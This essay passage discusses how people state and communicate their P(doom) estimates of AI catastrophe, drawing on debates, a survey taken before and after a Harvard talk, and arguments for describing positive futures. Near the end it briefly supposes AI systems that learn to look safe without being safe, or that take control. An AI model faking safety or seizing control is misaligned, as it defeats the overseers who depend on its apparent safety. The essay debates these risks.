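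Some work would both lower the chance of catastrophe and improve the future if we avoid one. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power would avoid a permanent dictatorship, which many people count as an existential catastrophe, and would also leave more people able to influence what happens afterwards. The two goals conflict more when a policy makes AI easier to control but leaves that control with very few people. Suppose such a policy raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe (S) from 80% to 90%, but lowered the value of the future if we avoid it (F) from 10% to 8% of the best possible. P(doom) would halve, but the expected value of the future would fall from 8% to 7.2% of the best possible.

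## Stating an estimate to others

When Marta tells somebody her P(doom), the listener learns how large she thinks the risk is and also makes guesses about her, such as whose side she is on. People who work on AI now ask one another for the number so often that Zuckerman (2026), in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, calls it "de rigueur", though some of the people most worried about AI wish others would stop asking.

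### The number as a badge

Isaac King objects to the term "P(doom)" partly because, he says, a high number has become a badge among people who worry about AI. He also argues that outsiders find the term easy to mock, and that once the public thinks of "doomers" as a single group, one bad argument from any of them is enough to discredit the rest.

Yudkowsky dislikes the habit too. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints his full thread, in which he writes that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading AGI arrival dates at parties, but they then started trading P(doom)s. He thinks the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Stating one also takes a precision that most people have never practised, and two people can give the same number while disagreeing about nearly everything behind it. He would rather ask people for the smallest policy that would be enough to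 prevent extinction.

Yudkowsky's question has the advantage that "nothing", "safety tests" and "a worldwide ban" are obviously different answers. One reader recalled arguing fruitlessly with another man about the value of free speech until he described the rules he wanted for social media. The other man wanted the same rules, and the argument ended. But other readers asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant. They also asked whether a policy that left a 10% risk would count as preventing extinction, and trying to settle that means estimating P(doom) again.

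Neel Nanda told Palisade that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, but he has also refused to give an interviewer his P(doom). He said that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

King also worries about general audiences. Most people find it odd to put a percentage on something that has never happened, and odd to hear that AI might kill everyone. He thinks hearing both at once puts them off both. Scientists who warned about climate change and nuclear war made plenty of estimates, but didn't build their public case around them. He would tell people that AI is risky without giving a percentage, and get them used to percentages on uncontroversial subjects, such as whether he will go to a party tonight.

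One reader replied that people can answer "it's risky" by saying that every technology is risky and we are still here. The reader added that it is hard to respond to this without saying how likely the disaster is, and thought that believing AI may kill everyone sets a person apart far more than the term does. King admits that his view is speculation based on many arguments on Twitter. A researcher could test it by giving one group a warning with a percentage and another group the same warning without one.

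### What a listener can learn from one answer

Shapira asks nearly every guest on his podcast for a P(doom). He agrees that there would be little point in asking if they all answered between 10% and 90%, but more than a third of them either give a more extreme number or dispute the question. He estimates that he gets only about one bit of information from the answer, but an important one.

A bit is the information gained from one toss of a fair coin. If one guest in three has a P(doom) outside the 10–90% range, learning whether a particular guest does gives 0.92 bits on average. At a meeting where one person in 100 is outside that range, the same question gives only 0.08 bits. It can therefore be much less useful to ask colleagues than strangers.

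His main example is the debate between Tegmark and Ball in November 2025. Shapira asked Ball how likely an extinction-scale catastrophe was if governments added no further regulation. Ball, answering about AI systems taking control and killing large numbers of people, said "it's 0.01% or something like that". Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if it stayed legal for companies to launch superintelligence. Shapira concluded that the two men's policy positions followed entirely from their estimates, and that they would have similar ideas if they agreed on 25% or 40%.

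But the two numbers were answers to different questions. Tegmark's covered any loss of control, even one that killed nobody. He later explained that he was "quite optimistic" overall because he didn't expect China to allow a race to superintelligence.

The two men also disagreed about regulators. Ball said he wouldn't worry about a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support it. He was more afraid of officials who would block a useful model to protect jobs, and of licences that would help a small group rule everyone else. He would still have had both fears if he had put the risk of a takeover at 30%. Tegmark had asked whether a permanent version of Orwell's *1984* counted as doom, but nobody answered. If it had counted, Ball's number might have been far higher, because he considered some kinds of AI-assisted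 tyranny very likely.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a more modest claim, that hearing someone's p(doom) helps the listener choose what to discuss next. It argues that the number is of little use between two people who already know the arguments, because they could be discussing how the world might survive instead. In other conversations, the number lets the listener ask "why?".

Asking "why?" matters most when someone gives a low estimate. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates below 1% and could summarise most of the arguments, whereas the author assumes that someone who says "less than 1%" probably doesn't know them. A listener who explains the arguments without asking first may be repeating what the person already knows.

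Giving a number can also correct a false impression. One LessWrong reader points out that many AI safety researchers are cheerful, so people who meet them assume they are optimistic. If asked about the risk, they say it is "high", as a climate scientist might say about climate change. People have to ask for a number to learn that some of these researchers expect AI to kill them.

### Getting people to notice the risk

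Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defends the term "P(doom)" because it is catchy. He thinks most people would otherwise ignore the possibility that AI could end humanity. A critic replied that people could spread a better idea instead.

The events of September 2026 partly support Mowshowitz. Hubinger's estimate reached newspapers around the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such numbers mislead people, write that P(doom) rhetoric is now driving public debate "to an unprecedented degree". But Hubinger didn't need the term in his post, since he named the event and gave a time period, and Coxon's thread drew huge attention without a percentage.

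An estimate that gets attention can also be misunderstood. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether there is any point in paying into a pension, and gives the wrong deadline, as several other outlets did. Even with that deadline, people would have a 90% chance of living past 2030 and perhaps needing the pension. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She thinks forecasts of doom do more harm than good.

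People who hear an estimate will also want to know how the disaster could happen. Asked this on a New York Times podcast, Coxon admitted that "the concrete scenario is actually a tough question" and suggested that a future version of Claude might hack a military drone and fly it around killing people. That scenario doesn't explain how everybody would die.

Zuckerman finds it much easier to describe a dystopia. He repeats the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's suggestion that people think less about P(doom) and more about "P(dystopia)", especially the chance that governments use AI surveillance to stay in power. This may be good advice, but being easier to describe doesn't make a future more likely. The two probabilities also overlap, since many people would count a permanent surveillance state as an existential catastrophe.

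### Before and after an evening at Harvard

The public event at Harvard, where the audience began with a mean estimate of 50.5%, offers some evidence of how talking about the risk affects people's views. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* together, so Soares helped to assess the effect of his own talk.

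About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Estimates changed most among the people who knew least about the subject.

| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
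|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row reflects only two people changing their minds, so it doesn't show that experts found the talk unconvincing. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence. They may well have learned something from an hour's discussion, but that is little time to become more confident about humanity's future.

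This audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Half of those who came didn't complete both surveys, and people annoyed by the talk may have been more likely to leave without answering. Others may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, though the survey was anonymous.

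Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. They also didn't ask the audience again a month later, so we don't know how long the changes lasted. The study can't settle the argument about the term, because the audience heard an hour of reasons as well as a number.

### Three reasons to describe success

Some people think that anyone who warns about AI should also describe how things could go well. They may believe such descriptions motivate people, give planners a goal, or correct forecasts that are too gloomy. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the other two.

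Rudolf and Florence mostly make the first two in *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They think hopes for AI have shrunk as the technology has come closer, because some people are busy trying to prevent extinction and others don't want to sound like science fiction. They describe a future with AI tutors for everyone, AI negotiators that find compromises between hostile countries, cures for disease, and enough wealth for people to spend their time on friends, art and sport.

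Some writers argue that people need a shared story to work together, but they don't measure whether such stories make anyone work harder. Personal accounts are mixed. One forecaster on LessWrong says that raising his P(doom) from 70% to 80% made him think harder about whether he was doing the most useful work, while lowering it from 80% to 60% made him more confident that his work could succeed.

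Hope can also motivate the people who build dangerous systems. Rudolf and Florence warn that talk of catastrophe can backfire, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky got him interested in AI. But they also mention that Google DeepMind began with the hopeful ambition to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

The case for a target depends less on psychology. Someone who aims only to avoid extinction has no reason to prefer a free world to a permanent dictatorship. A target such as giving everyone a good AI adviser requires people to think about who will control the advisers and who can afford them. Harford suggests that the mainframe company whose planners carefully forecast computing demand should have hired a science-fiction writer instead.

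A detailed target can also reveal doubtful assumptions. Rudolf and Florence expect greater wealth to make people happier, because average life satisfaction is higher in richer countries (its correlation with the logarithm of income per person is 0.79). The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected satisfaction to stay almost flat even if AI made the world much richer. Comparing countries today may be a poor guide to what happens when all of them get richer, so a plan to make people happier should probably include more than growth.

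Only the claim about gloomy forecasts concerns the probability itself. Karnofsky supported it in 2023 with a deliberately unglamorous scenario in which AI safety stayed a small field and made no surprising discoveries. Even then, he saw more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

In Karnofsky's story, developers build AI about as capable as people and manage to make it safe, partly by luck and partly through fairly ordinary measures. For example, they train some AI systems to point out dangers in others, and attack their own systems to find faults. Safe systems then greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and help people do safety research, repair insecure software or persuade governments to act. He thinks most successful projects look messy up close, and that a mosquito net with holes in it can still prevent malaria.

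Karnofsky's story is a good answer to anyone who can't imagine how humanity could survive, but it shows only that survival is possible. He considered three common objections to it and thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would ruin the plan, the plan would have a 78% chance of failing. One of his reasons for hope has also weakened. When he wrote, developers trained models mostly to predict text, with very little training by reward, but they now use much more training by reward.

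Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave disaster a lower probability when they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes. This is some evidence that considering good outcomes changes people's estimates, but we can't tell from the survey which answer is closer to the truth. An optimist who has only thought about benefits, such as cures for cancer, might need to consider bad outcomes and raise their estimate of disaster.

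### Expecting the worst and trying anyway

People should lower their P(doom) if they find a good reason to expect success, but not because they want or need hope. One LessWrong reader imagines the captain of a school football team that is about to play top professionals. The captain should look for any strategy that might work and encourage the team, while still expecting to lose. His forecast is pessimistic, but it would be unfair to conclude that he is a pessimist by character.

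How hard someone should try depends on what the effort can change. Lowering the risk from 80% to 79% saves as many possible futures as lowering it from 20% to 19%. Karnofsky is fairly hopeful, but he didn't write his story to help people relax. He thinks effort is worth most when the outcome could still go either way.

Gloomy forecasts may discourage people so much that they give up, which would increase the danger. A forecaster who expects this can include it in her estimate and spend more time talking about what people could do. Announcing 20% when she believes 60% would only mislead the people who rely on her to decide which precautions to take.

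### An estimate with its reasons

Scott Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* after someone misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, and his forecast of AGI shows how to make an estimate harder to misinterpret. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then explains why it might come earlier or later.

The post about Yudkowsky's thread advises people to give a range if they can't defend a precise number, and to separate the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques from the overall risk. A reader warned that listeners will quote the conditional figure as if it were the forecast, so it seems safer to give the overall figure first.

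Marta could follow this advice with the estimates she has already made, rounding the main ones to the nearest five:

> "I think there's about a 30% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. That includes human extinction (about 9 of the 30 points), AI systems permanently taking over, and other permanent disasters, such as a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. A good argument could move me anywhere between 15% and 50%. This is my own view, before adjusting for what other people think. I'm not assuming that anyone builds superintelligence, but I think there's a 90% chance that someone does by 2100. I think governments are as likely as not to require a licence to build it. I'd put the chance of catastrophe at a little over 20% with licences and about 40% without them. I mainly worry that training could teach an AI to look safe without being safe, and that competing companies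 won't wait to find out whether it is. My number isn't higher because ordinary safety methods might work, and because early accidents might frighten governments into acting. I'd lower it a lot if somebody invented a safety test that an AI couldn't pass by pretending. I give about 45% to a middling future, where superintelligence never arrives, brings only modest gains, or makes rich countries far richer while the poorer half of the world lags behind. The other 25% is for a good future, where rich countries are at least ten times richer and the poorer half of the world lives at least as well as a typical person in a rich country does now."
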